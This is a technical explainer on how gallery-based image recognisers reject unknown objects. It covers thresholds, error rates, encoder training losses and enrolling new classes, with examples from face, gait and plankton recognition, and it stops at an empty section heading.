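# Rejecting unknown objects in recognisers that match against a reference gallery

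## What a gallery-based recogniser does and why it must be able to answer "unknown"

A gallery-based recogniser is a computer-vision system that names an object by finding the most similar image in a stored collection of labelled images. The collection is called the gallery, and the image to be identified is called the query, or the probe in biometrics. An operator can add a new class of object by adding a few labelled photographs to the gallery, a step called enrolment, without retraining the system. Face recognition works this way, and *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) lists whale and dolphin identification, speaker identification and authorship attribution among the other settings.

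The weakness of the design is that the system always finds a nearest reference image, with a label attached, even for an object that nobody enrolled. It therefore needs a rule for answering "unknown". Much of the evidence on how well such rules work comes from face recognition, because that field has the longest record of large tests that include people absent from the gallery.

### One query, step by step

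Suppose a camera above a workbench photographs an object. A detector or a person first crops the picture so that the object fills most of it. A neural network called an encoder then turns the crop into an embedding, which is a vector of often several hundred numbers. Engineers train the encoder so that images of similar objects produce vectors that point in similar directions.

The same encoder has already processed every reference image in the gallery, so the system can compare the query's embedding with theirs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems compare the query with every reference separately. Others first average the references of each class into a single vector, called a prototype, and compare the query with that. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*,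 Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) tried both methods on galleries with three photographs per person.

Write z for the embedding of the query and g for the embedding of a reference or prototype. The system finds the g with the largest cos(z, g), notes its class c, and keeps the similarity as the score s. With a threshold t, the decision is:

- if s ≥ t, answer c
- if s < t, answer "unknown"

This rule rejects some unknown objects but misses others, as an invented example shows. A gallery holds three classes, mug, kettle and drill, and the threshold is 0.75. A hairdryer has a barrel and a pistol grip, so its best match is the drill, at 0.71. This is below the threshold, so the system correctly answers "unknown". An impact driver, a power tool that drives screws and belongs to none of the three classes, scores 0.88 against the drill, so the system wrongly labels it "drill".

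The recogniser worked as designed in the second case, because the score measures resemblance to a reference and the impact driver does resemble the drill. The rule works to the extent that unknown objects resemble the gallery's contents less than enrolled objects do. A lookalike unknown (an unknown object that closely resembles a gallery class) does not meet that condition.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

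An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number. Adding a hairdryer class means changing that layer and training again. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that such a classifier always supplies a most likely class, so it gives any object from outside the list the name of a class on it. That wrong name may also have a high confidence score. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argue that this forced choice leads to the well-known cases in which a network confidently classifies an image that means nothing to a person.

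Closed-set recognition assumes that every query belongs to a listed class. Open-set recognition drops this assumption and requires the system both to tell the known classes apart and to reject everything else.

A gallery-based recogniser stores its list of classes in a database instead of in the network. In the face systems that Günther and colleagues describe, the network runs only up to the layer that outputs the embedding, and the people in its training photographs are generally not the people enrolled in the gallery. This makes it easy to add new classes. It doesn't help the recogniser reject unknown objects, because every query has a highest similarity score, even when its class isn't in the gallery. Adding references can raise an unknown object's highest score but never lower it.

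Without a threshold, the recogniser assigns every image to the reference closest in direction, so the three objects in the invented gallery divide up the entire space of possible images. A threshold of 0.75 limits each reference to a cone of directions within about 41 degrees of it. In several hundred dimensions, these cones cover a tiny share of all directions, but unknown objects can still fall inside them because embeddings of real objects are not evenly spread. A good encoder places handheld power tools near one another, which is why the impact driver falls inside the drill's cone.

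Good results on closed-set tests are weak evidence about rejection. Günther and colleagues enrolled 602 people from a public collection of face photographs in a gallery. One set of queries showed only those people, and other sets added some or all of 5,166 people who were not enrolled. With the same encoder and gallery throughout, plain cosine similarity did well on the first set but poorly once the queries included people outside the gallery.

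Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalised the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They observed that almost all visual recognition experiments had tested systems only on classes known at training time. They defined open-set recognition as minimising two risks together: errors on the training data, and open space risk, which is the risk of assigning a known label in regions far from any training example. Rejection itself was older. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) credits Scheirer and colleagues with the first formalisation but cites earlier work on open-set face identification, including an evaluation framework by Phillips and colleagues.

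Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is. Where the system must recognise exactly the classes it has examples of, openness equals 1 − √(2K / (K + M)), where K is the number of those classes and M is the number of classes that appear in use. If a hundred kinds of object cross the workbench, including the three known classes, the openness is about 76 per cent. The formula does not account for how similar the classes are, so a hundred kinds of fruit would give the same figure as a hundred kinds of power tool.

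### Outcomes and error rates

Rejecting the hairdryer was a correct rejection. A query can end in four other ways:

- **Correct acceptance:** a known object gets its right name.
- **False acceptance:** an unknown object gets the name of a gallery class.
- **Confusion:** a known object gets the name of another gallery class.
- **False rejection:** a known object gets the answer "unknown".

False acceptances and confusions both give an object the wrong name, so "misidentification" is a natural word for either, but Erlygin and colleagues use it only for confusions. Three more invented queries complete the set.

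| Query | Best match | Second-best class | Answer at t = 0.75 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill from a new angle | drill, 0.91 | kettle, 0.38 | "drill" | correct acceptance |
| Hairdryer | drill, 0.71 | kettle, 0.44 | "unknown" | correct rejection |
| Impact driver | drill, 0.88 | kettle, 0.35 | "drill" | false acceptance |
| Kettle from above | mug, 0.79 | kettle, 0.77 | "mug" | confusion |
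| Mug in deep shadow | mug, 0.68 | kettle, 0.55 | "unknown" | false rejection |

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches with unknown queries that return at least one accepted match, which here is one in two. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches with known queries that fail to return the right match above the threshold, which here is two in three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures FNIR on "mated" searches, where the gallery holds an entry for the query's true identity, and FPIR on "non-mated" searches, where it does not.

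AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known query scores higher than a random unknown one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five queries form six such pairs and the known object wins three, so the AUROC is 0.5. (The example is rigged to contain every outcome, and a usable system would do far better.)

AUROC involves no threshold, so a high value does not help an operator choose one. It also does not measure whether the name was right, so the kettle that the system took for a mug counts as a success against the hairdryer because its score of 0.79 is higher than the hairdryer's 0.71. In a system that returns a single name, FNIR counts confusions and false rejections together, although "mug" and "unknown" are very different mistakes for anyone about to act on the answer. Raising the threshold in the example to 0.90 removes both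 wrong names, but FNIR stays at two in three because the kettle changes from a confusion to a false rejection.

Raising the threshold never raises FPIR and never lowers FNIR. Face recognition shows most clearly how steep this trade-off can become. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports searches of a gallery of 12 million people. With good portraits and no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1 per cent of mated searches. With a threshold strict enough that only one non-mated search in a thousand returned anybody, the two best algorithms missed the right person in between 3 and 5 per cent of mated searches, and the other leading algorithms did so in more than 8 per cent. Algorithms have improved since, so these figures are out of date, but the cause that Grother and colleagues gave is more durable.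 Poor or old photographs lower the scores of enrolled people, while twins and other lookalikes raise the scores of strangers, so the two groups' scores overlap.

The figure a user most wants is the chance that an accepted name is wrong, which depends on how often unknown objects turn up as well as on the FPIR and FNIR. In an invented example, a system has an FPIR of 2 per cent and an FNIR of 5 per cent, and for simplicity all its misses are false rejections. If 500 of 1,000 queries are known, it returns 475 right names and 10 wrong ones, so about one name in fifty is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 are known, it returns 19 right names and about 20 wrong ones. The second case is typical of a watch-list, where, as Günther and colleagues remark, one would hope that most people passing the camera are not on the list.

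### Unknown, unusual and ambiguous

Out-of-distribution detection is a related problem that people often confuse with rejecting unknown objects. It looks for inputs that differ from the data a model was trained on. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift for a model that learned dogs from pictures taken on grass. A fox is a semantic shift for a model that learned only dogs and cats.

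An open-set recogniser should name the dog and reject the fox. A detector that flags everything unusual would reject both, and on the workbench it would also reject the mug in shadow. An unknown object can also be a typical input. The encoder may have seen thousands of well-lit hairdryers in training, but a hairdryer is still unknown if it isn't in the gallery. Once it is enrolled, the same photograph shows a known object, even though the network hasn't changed.

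Declining to choose between two known classes is a different problem from rejecting an unknown object. Statisticians have long studied classifiers with a reject option. Mahdavi and Carvalho trace the best thresholds for this option to Chow, who assumed that one knows in advance how common each class is. Geng and colleagues stress that this work keeps the closed-set assumption, under which the object belongs to one of the listed classes but the classifier doesn't have enough evidence to tell which. The kettle described earlier is such a case. Its margin, the similarity of the best class minus that of the second-best, is only 0.02, so a rule that rejected small margins would have caught the error.

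The same rule would have accepted the impact driver. Its margin is 0.53, the same as the real drill's, so no other class is a close match and the result looks no more ambiguous. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, states that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system.

### Acting on the name

How much harm a wrong name does depends on what happens after the search. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on the state of the technology, contrasts two ways of running a search. In an investigation, the threshold is effectively zero, so the system returns its best candidates whatever their scores, and a human reviewer is supposed to reject the wrong ones. In "lights out" identification, the system accepts a match above the threshold as correct without human review. The system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy.

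Both arrangements can fail on an unknown. A search for someone who is not in the gallery gives the investigator a list of only wrong people, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) names wrongful arrest as a possible result. Where no person reviews the match, only the threshold can reject an unknown. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls thresholding "simple but brittle", because the best value changes with the algorithm, the conditions of use and the people being photographed. A robot that mistakes the impact driver for a drill may waste a minute, but other machines act on a name in ways that nobody can undo. For both objects and faces, the practical question is how far anyone can trust a rejection rule when a person or a machine acts on the names it accepts.

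## Choosing or training the encoder

The encoder determines how close the impact driver's embedding lies to the drill's, and if the two nearly coincide, no threshold can separate them. The encoder also has to work on classes that were absent from its training data, because an operator may enrol new kinds of object after training. Embeddings of a new class should lie close together and far from those of everything else. If the system uses a single threshold for the whole gallery, the spread of embeddings should also be similar from one class to the next.

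Published results need careful reading because, in most research on open-set recognition, the known classes are the ones in the training set. A gallery of objects is usually closer to biometrics, where enrolled people and strangers are equally new to the encoder, as Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Biometrics*.

### Training on pairs and triplets

Engineers train an encoder by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings are badly arranged. The contrastive loss works on two images at a time. If d is the distance between their embeddings and m is a chosen margin, the loss is:

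- d², if the images show the same class
- max(0, m − d)², if they show different classes

Reducing it draws images of one class together and pushes images of different classes apart until they are at least m from each other.

The triplet loss works on three images: an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class.

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Suppose the anchor and the positive are two photographs of a hammer, 0.6 apart, and the negative is a mallet, 0.7 from the anchor. With m = 0.2, the loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1. The mallet is already farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than m. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity equals 1 − d²/2, so the positive scores 0.82 against the anchor and the mallet scores 0.76. Both would pass a threshold of 0.75. If training changes the distances to 0.5 and 0.75, the loss falls to zero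 and the mallet's score drops to 0.72, below the threshold.

A zero loss doesn't guarantee that one threshold will suit every class, though. If two photographs of a bowl are 0.9 apart and a plate is 1.15 from the anchor, the loss is also zero, but the bowl photographs' similarity is only about 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would reject the bowl, and one low enough to accept it would also accept the mallet as a hammer. This can happen because the loss compares distances from the same anchor, while a threshold applies one fixed number to scores from different queries.

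Su and colleagues also object that every triplet with a loss above zero pushes on the embeddings with the same strength, whether the negative is almost identical to the anchor or only slightly too close. Engineers often compensate by picking the hardest negatives, the ones nearest the anchor. This makes training sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a hammer mislabelled as a mallet looks like a very hard negative.

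### ArcFace and the angular margin

Another way to train an encoder is to have it classify the training classes and then discard the classification layer. During training, each class j has its own vector, and θ_j is the angle between that vector and the image's embedding. ArcFace, which Deng and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2019, computes the loss for an image of class y as:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

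The sum runs over all the other classes. The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class after the margin m makes the task harder.

Common settings are m = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and s = 64. Suppose an image lies 40 degrees from its own class vector and 65 degrees from the nearest other class vector. Without a margin, the two cosines are 0.77 and 0.42. Multiplying them by 64 makes the difference so large that the loss is practically zero, and training leaves the image where it is. The margin increases the 40 degrees to 69 in the formula, so the correct class's cosine drops to 0.36, below the other class's 0.42, and the loss rises to about 3.8. Training therefore keeps moving the image towards its own class, which makes classes tighter and widens the gaps between them.

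The scale s is needed because a cosine cannot exceed 1. With s = 1 and a thousand classes, even an ideal image that has a cosine of 1 to its own class and 0 to all the others would get a probability of only 0.3 per cent for the right class. A larger scale lets the probability approach 1. Pereira, Joly and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification*, describe the scale as a temperature that controls how concentrated the probabilities are.

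Their experiments used the same loss without the margin, known as the normalised softmax. They trained a small network on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether it could distinguish the other two classes given a few labelled examples. The normalised softmax reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for triplet loss and 70 per cent for contrastive loss. With five classes held out, the figures were 55, 30 and 33 per cent respectively.

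The size of that lead is hard to trust. On a similar test with five held-out classes of clothing, triplet loss scored 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so its training had probably failed for some other reason. Every query also belonged to one of the candidate classes, so the experiments did not test rejection.

### Losses designed for rejection

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, addressed the problem of the bowl and the mallet directly. They gave each training class a fixed point, called an anchor, and trained the network to place images near the anchor of their class. (This is a different use of the word from the anchor in a triplet.) With N classes, the network outputs N numbers, and the anchor for class i has the value 10 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If d_j is the distance from an image to anchor j and y is the right class,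 the loss is:

L = log(1 + Σ e^(d_y − d_j)) + λ·d_y

The sum again covers the other classes. The logarithm is small when the correct anchor is much nearer than the rest. The last term, with λ = 0.1, penalises the distance to the correct anchor. An image at distance 2 from the correct anchor and 13 and 14 from two others has a loss of 0.2. If all three distances are 10 greater, the gaps are the same but the loss is 1.2, so training continues to pull the image towards the correct anchor.

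The method scores a query against each class by multiplying its distance to the class's anchor by one minus the probability of that class, and it rejects the query as unknown if the smallest product exceeds a threshold. Miller and colleagues intended a low score to require both a short distance to an anchor and a high probability for that class. But either factor alone can make the product small, so an image far from every anchor can still be accepted if one anchor is much nearer than the others.

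Class Anchor Clustering had its largest lead over earlier methods on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.61 for the best of the seven earlier methods, and it classified known images as accurately as an ordinary network. With only four known classes, it did worse than one rival, at about 0.87 against 0.93. Most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on the exact formula for the loss. When Miller and colleagues gave the same fixed anchors to center loss, an older loss from face recognition, it reached 0.765 on TinyImageNet, against 0.772 for Class Anchor Clustering in that comparison.

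The results look worse on a stricter measure. Miller and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, used classes from the related CIFAR-100 as unknowns and let the network accept 1 per cent of the unknown images. The network accepted and correctly named 32.5 per cent of the known images, compared with 23.4 per cent for a network trained in the ordinary way.

All of these known classes were training classes, so a newly enrolled object has no anchor of its own. Recognising it depends on whatever general structure the network has learned. Miller and colleagues concede that equal spacing between anchors may limit how much meaning the network learns, which could be a real drawback for a gallery.

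Su and colleagues designed their loss for the gallery case by making each training batch imitate an open-set search. They randomly divide the people in each batch into those who are "enrolled" and those who are not. They split the enrolled people's images between a small gallery and the queries, and use everyone else's images only as queries.

For each enrolled query, the loss compares its score s against the right gallery entry with the scores τ of the batch's unknowns against the same entry. Each comparison gives σ(α(s − τ)), where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and α sets its steepness. With α = 6, a query with s = 0.70 gets 0.65 against an unknown with τ = 0.60, but 0.47 against one with τ = 0.72. The loss averages these values and multiplies the average by a second quantity, which is high when the right entry outranks the rest of the gallery, so the product is high only when both factors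 are.

A further term lowers the unknowns' scores by penalising a weighted average of each unknown's similarities to the gallery, with more weight on the higher ones. Similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.49, whereas a plain average would give 0.40. Su and colleagues preferred this to penalising only the highest similarity, which would leave similarities just below it unpenalised.

They added the loss to existing encoders for faces, gait (the way a person walks) and person re-identification, which matches whole bodies across cameras. The table gives percentages without and with the new loss. Accuracy is the share of queries whose correct match ranked first in tests where every query was enrolled.

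| Test and encoder | Accuracy | FNIR at 1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Faces in surveillance video, AdaFace | 68.4 → 69.9 | 38.4 → 36.7 |
| Gait3D, GaitBase | 64.6 → 64.8 | 86.4 → 83.0 |
| Gait3D, SwinGait | 72.4 → 75.3 | 83.5 → 79.3 |
| GREW (gait), SwinGait | 79.3 → 80.4 | 58.3 → 57.3 |
| CCVID (re-identification), CAL | 82.6 → 84.8 | 33.9 → 30.8 |

The gains are consistent but small, both in absolute terms and relative to the variation between galleries. For gait and re-identification, Su and colleagues repeated each test with 50 random choices of the people to leave out, and the standard deviation across these choices was larger than the improvement in every test. A t-test on CCVID gave a p-value of about 0.0005, but the choices aren't independent because they reuse the same people.

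The remaining error rates are very high, even though these tests counted a search as successful if the right person ranked anywhere in the top 20 and scored above the threshold. Almost all the misses were correct matches that scored too low.

In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) later used the loss to train the gait encoder of FarSight, which recognises people in video from up to a kilometre away. The loss reduced FNIR at 1 per cent FPIR from 79.7 to 77.4 per cent. The right person was in the top 20 in 98.7 per cent of closed-set searches, with or without the loss. The two papers share several authors at Michigan State University, and neither tested objects.

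### Using a frozen general-purpose encoder

An operator may not need to train an encoder. Meta's DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) are encoders trained on very large collections of unlabelled photographs to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. An engineer can download such an encoder, leave its weights frozen and use its embeddings in a gallery the same day.

He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DINO Eats CLIP*, compared frozen and adapted features on 3D objects from classes absent from the training data. They rendered each object from several viewpoints, put the views through a frozen DINO encoder and averaged the embeddings. This method retrieved objects of the same class better than frozen features from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Further training on the seen classes made the features overfit severely to them.

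As a remedy, He and colleagues keep the DINO encoder frozen and train a small network, called an adapter, on top of it. The final embedding is a weighted mixture of the original average and the adapter's output, which preserves the general-purpose features. They also invent training examples for classes they have no 3D models of. They take the CLIP embedding of a real view, shift it by the difference between the text embeddings of two class names, and convert the result into a DINO-style embedding. The adapter learns to distinguish these invented classes too. They report better retrieval than earlier methods, but retrieval only ranks objects that are present, so it can't show whether an unknown object would fall below a threshold.

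Broad training does not remove the need for rejection either. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) covers models like CLIP, which name an image by comparing it with a list of written class names. These models still give unknown objects names from the list, and lengthening the list to cover more kinds of object made them worse at both naming and rejection.

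Fine-tuning is most likely to help when telling gallery entries apart depends on differences that models rarely learn from general photographs, and when labelled examples of many comparable classes are available. Gait is an example. Liu and colleagues replaced FarSight's older gait encoder with one that adds gait-specific training to a large general-purpose vision model. The share of searches with the right person in the top 20 rose from 49.5 to 93.2 per cent, and FNIR at 1 per cent FPIR fell from 96.7 to 75.9 per cent. Other parts of the system also changed, so the new encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

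The number of training classes matters as well as the number of images. Pereira and colleagues trained the same network on 10, 16, 28 or 43 plant species, with equal amounts of data per training pass, and tested it on species it had never seen. Training on 28 species gave the best results on new species. Training on 10 gave the worst, although that network had the highest accuracy on its own species, at 73 per cent. The network trained on 43 came second to last on new species and reached only 40 per cent accuracy on its own. An operator with photographs of only a dozen products probably has too few classes to fine-tune a whole encoder safely, and would do better to start with a frozen one.

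### Does better naming bring better rejection?

An engineer comparing encoders will usually find figures for closed-set accuracy but not for rejection. The accuracy figures might be enough, because Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at rejecting classes they had not been trained on. Many researchers had expected accurate classifiers to be poor at this because they would be overfitted to their training classes.

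They first trained a small network with three methods on the standard benchmarks of the time. Each benchmark used some classes of a dataset for training and the others as unknowns. Across the results, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. This figure pools datasets ranging from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some datasets are harder on both measures.

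A larger experiment avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues trained networks of many designs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes. The "easy" set had classes unlike the training classes in meaning, and the "hard" set had similar ones. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 on both. One design, the Vision Transformer, did not fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

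An ordinary classifier trained for longer, with more varied image distortions and softened labels, matched or beat specialised rejection methods and achieved the best published results on four of six benchmarks. This result was important because the field had been comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

The theoretical explanation is less certain. Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate classifier tends to be better calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so low confidence should indicate a new class. This assumes that unknown objects produce low confidence, but the impact driver did not.

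Later results support the trend but show that rejection can also change without a change in closed-set accuracy. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports an AUROC 1 to 2 points above the state of the art on sets of similar-looking birds, cars and aircraft, while maintaining closed-set accuracy. The known classes were again ones used in training.

The biometric tests are closer to gallery matching. Su and colleagues argue for going beyond closed-set accuracy, but their results partly support Vaze and colleagues. Across the six existing gait encoders they tested on Gait3D, accuracy and FNIR had a correlation of about −0.98, so the more accurate encoders also missed fewer people at a fixed FPIR. Among encoders of similar accuracy, this correlation does not hold. On the re-identification set MEVID, three encoders had accuracies between 48.1 and 48.4 per cent, but their FNIR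 ranged from 67 to 77 per cent. A fourth was four points more accurate but no better at rejection than the best of the three. Scores on this set varied a lot between draws, so the exact order may not hold.

FarSight is a clearer exception, because choosing between its gait and face encoders by closed-set accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at open-set search. On the same set of videos, the gait encoder put the right person in the top 20 in 93.2 per cent of closed-set searches, against 80.0 per cent for the face encoder. At 1 per cent FPIR, however, the gait encoder missed 75.9 per cent of enrolled people, while the face encoder missed 57.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal after retraining the system on a smaller public dataset. A correct match with a low score can still rank in the top 20 if the wrong entries score even lower, but a threshold rejects it.

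Closed-set accuracy is therefore reasonable for shortlisting encoders, especially those of the same design, but a poor basis for the final choice. Stronger encoders can even falsely accept more lookalikes, as the section on changed conditions and attacks describes.

### Comparing encoders on held-out classes

The comparison should use classes left out of training entirely. If an engineer sets aside only some images of each class, the encoder has already learned to separate every class in the test, and the result is a poor guide to how it will handle a drill enrolled next month. For example, Su and colleagues report that at 1 per cent FPIR, GaitBase missed 61 per cent of people from its training set and 86 per cent of people outside it.

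Suppose a warehouse has photographs of 200 kinds of tool. An engineer could fine-tune on 120 of them, use 40 to compare encoders and settings, and keep the last 40 for a final check. Within each group of 40, half the kinds go into a gallery with a few reference images each, and the other half act as unknowns. The engineer then sets every encoder's threshold to give the same FPIR and compares the FNIR. Both halves should include similar tools, such as different models of drill, because even a weak encoder can reject unknowns that look nothing like the gallery. The same procedure works for a frozen encoder, and a later section compares thirteen encoders on near-identical statues.

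One division is not enough to compare encoders reliably. Su and colleagues note that with 500 unknown queries, the five highest scores alone determine the threshold for 1 per cent FPIR, so a single odd photograph can change the ranking of two encoders. They therefore took the median over 50 random divisions. Testing every encoder on the same divisions also prevents an easy division from favouring one of them.

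A downloaded encoder has already been trained, so it is too late to hold out classes, and its training photographs may well have included common tools. The Vision Transformer in the ImageNet experiment had the advantage of this kind of earlier exposure. The safest test classes are the operator's own unusual objects, photographed with the camera the system will use.

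## Adding new classes to the gallery without retraining

The recogniser took the impact driver for a drill because the gallery had no impact drivers in it. Enrolling the missing class takes five steps:

1. Collect references. Photograph several impact drivers with the camera the system will use, from the angles and in the light that queries will have.
2. Check labels and duplicates. A second person confirms what each picture shows and removes near-identical frames, which would give one view extra weight in an average.
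3. Embed the pictures with the same cropping and the same encoder as the queries.
4. Store each embedding with its label, and keep the original photograph.
5. Re-check the threshold. Run a fixed set of test photographs against the enlarged gallery and measure FPIR and FNIR again. Test pictures of impact drivers that used to count as unknown now count as known.

Adding classes takes little computing time because the encoder doesn't change. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Large Scale Metric Learning for Distance-Based Image Classification*, enrolled about 10,000 classes by averaging the image features of each class, which took 48 minutes of processor time. Training a conventional classifier for every class took 280 days of processor time. But the trained classifiers were more accurate, correctly naming 22 per cent of test images, compared with 14 per cent for the averages.

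### Every reference or one prototype

A k-nearest-neighbours system stores every reference. It finds the k references most similar to the query and returns the most common class among them. With k = 1, it returns the class of the closest reference. A nearest-class-mean system stores one prototype per class and returns the class whose prototype is closest to the query.

Mensink and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 ImageNet classes with 1.2 million training images. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right class was not among the five best matches. For the results in the right-hand column, they first trained a linear transformation of the features to suit each method.

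| What the gallery stores | Plain distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every reference | 55.7 | 39.0 |
| One mean per class | 68.0 | 37.0 |
| Ten means per class | not reported | 34.6 |

With plain distances, storing every reference worked much better than storing one mean per class. Training made each class compact enough that a single mean did slightly better than a million separate references. These features predate modern encoders, so the exact gaps may be different with newer ones. An operator using a frozen general-purpose encoder can't assume that its classes are compact, and should try both methods.

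The number of references also affects the choice. Nearest neighbours worked best in these experiments with k between 100 and 250, which is impossible with five photographs per class. The error of the class means levelled off at about 100 images per class. For classes with ten images or fewer, Mensink and colleagues reduced the error by mixing the mean with an estimate based on related classes. They did not test rejection, which this could make worse by moving the impact driver's prototype towards those of similar tools. A later section covers how the number of references affects rejection for near-identical statues.

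Memory matters only for very large galleries. The 1.2 million feature vectors took up about 20 gigabytes, while a thousand mean vectors of the same length would need about 17 megabytes. But a gallery of 1,000 classes with 20 references each, stored as 768-number embeddings, needs only about 60 megabytes, so most workshops could keep every reference.

### A class with two views

The mean of a class's embeddings can fall where none of its photographs do. For example, a clothes iron looks very different from the side and from below. If embeddings had only two dimensions, each would be a direction on a circle. Two side views of the iron might lie at 0 and 10 degrees, and two views of its base at 100 and 110 degrees. The mean of all four would point to 55 degrees, between the two groups.

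The table shows the scores of two queries, with the threshold still at 0.75.

| Query | Direction | Closest reference | One prototype | One prototype per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron from the side | 5° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Stapler (unknown) | 55° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With a single prototype, the system rejects the iron and accepts the stapler. No threshold can correct this, because the stapler scores higher than the iron. Storing every reference or one prototype per view gives the right answer for both.

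An operator can detect the problem before any query arrives by comparing each reference with its class prototype. Here the average similarity is 0.64, so a typical reference photograph of the iron would fail the threshold. A clustering algorithm such as k-means can then split the references into groups, and the gallery can store each group's mean. Mensink and colleagues obtained their ten means per class this way.

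Some evidence suggests that representing classes in finer detail helps with rejection as well as naming. *Online Open World Recognition* (De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo, 2016) tested several systems on streams of photographs from 100 known and 100 unknown classes. With one mean per class, known and unknown images had almost the same average confidence, leaving little room for a useful threshold. The two averages were clearly different in another system, which added a new centre whenever a training image fell outside the regions around the existing ones. That system also calculated confidence differently, so the extra centres may not explain the whole improvement.

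### Enrolling plankton the encoder had never seen

Plankton recognition is a good test of enrolment because the species present vary by region and season. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition Using Similarity Learning* (Badreldeen Bdawy Mohamed, Eerola and colleagues, 2022) used 63,074 images from the Baltic Sea, which an expert had sorted into 50 classes. Class sizes ranged from 19 to 12,280 images.

They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 40 of the classes with the ArcFace loss and treated the other 10 as unknown. Their gallery held 100 images per class. They gave each query the label of its most similar gallery image, unless the similarity was below a threshold set separately for each class. They repeated the experiment five times, so that every class was unknown once.

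The comparison was with OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method for adding an "unknown" answer to an ordinary classifier. The figures are percentages.

| Result | Gallery | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Known images named correctly, no threshold | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Known images named correctly, with threshold | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Unknown images rejected | 65.2 | 41.8 |

The gallery rejected many more unknowns than OpenMax but still labelled about 35 per cent of them as known species. These errors barely affect the study's overall accuracy of 92.3 per cent, which is so close to the accuracy on known images that the unknowns can have carried only about 3 per cent of the weight. If half the particles in a sample belonged to species not in the gallery, the same error rates would give an overall accuracy of about 79 per cent.

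Rejection by similarity can also miss most unknown objects. Badreldeen Bdawy Mohamed and colleagues cite an earlier plankton system by Teigen and colleagues that used five classes with five reference images each and rejected only 57 of 500 unknown images.

The thresholds in the Baltic study lowered accuracy on known species by only 1.3 points, so stricter ones might have been worthwhile. Stricter thresholds also reject more known objects, as Mojžíšek and Hůla found in a small study of birds, *Image Classifier with Dynamic Set of Known Classes*. They enrolled 69 species and used 10 others as unknowns. For each class, a small network compared the query with the five most similar references and estimated the probability that they matched. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 increased the share of unknown birds rejected from 65 to 84 per cent, but it also increased the share of known birds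 rejected from 5.5 to 15.5 per cent.

Badreldeen Bdawy Mohamed and colleagues then added the 10 left-out plankton species to the gallery without changing the network. With all 50 species in the gallery, the best match was right for 84.5 per cent of queries. When both the gallery and the queries contained only the 10 new species, accuracy was 74.1 per cent.

The result for the new species alone is more worrying. Even with only 10 possible answers, the error rate was about 26 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the 40 species used in training. The network's features evidently separated its training species much better than the new ones. The right species was among the top two matches in 90 per cent of cases, so a person choosing between two candidates could correct many of the errors. The study gives no rejection rates after enrolment, so it is unclear how often the system would have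 answered "unknown" to a newly enrolled species.

Mensink and colleagues found a similar loss on photographs of everyday objects. They trained their transformation on 800 classes and enrolled 200 more, each as the mean of its feature vectors. With simple features, the top-five error on the 200 classes was 39.6 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent when training had included them. With features 16 times as long, the error rose from 30.6 to 37.8 per cent. Leaving the 200 classes out of training therefore reduced the advantage of the longer features from 5.9 percentage points to 1.8.

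### The open-world loop

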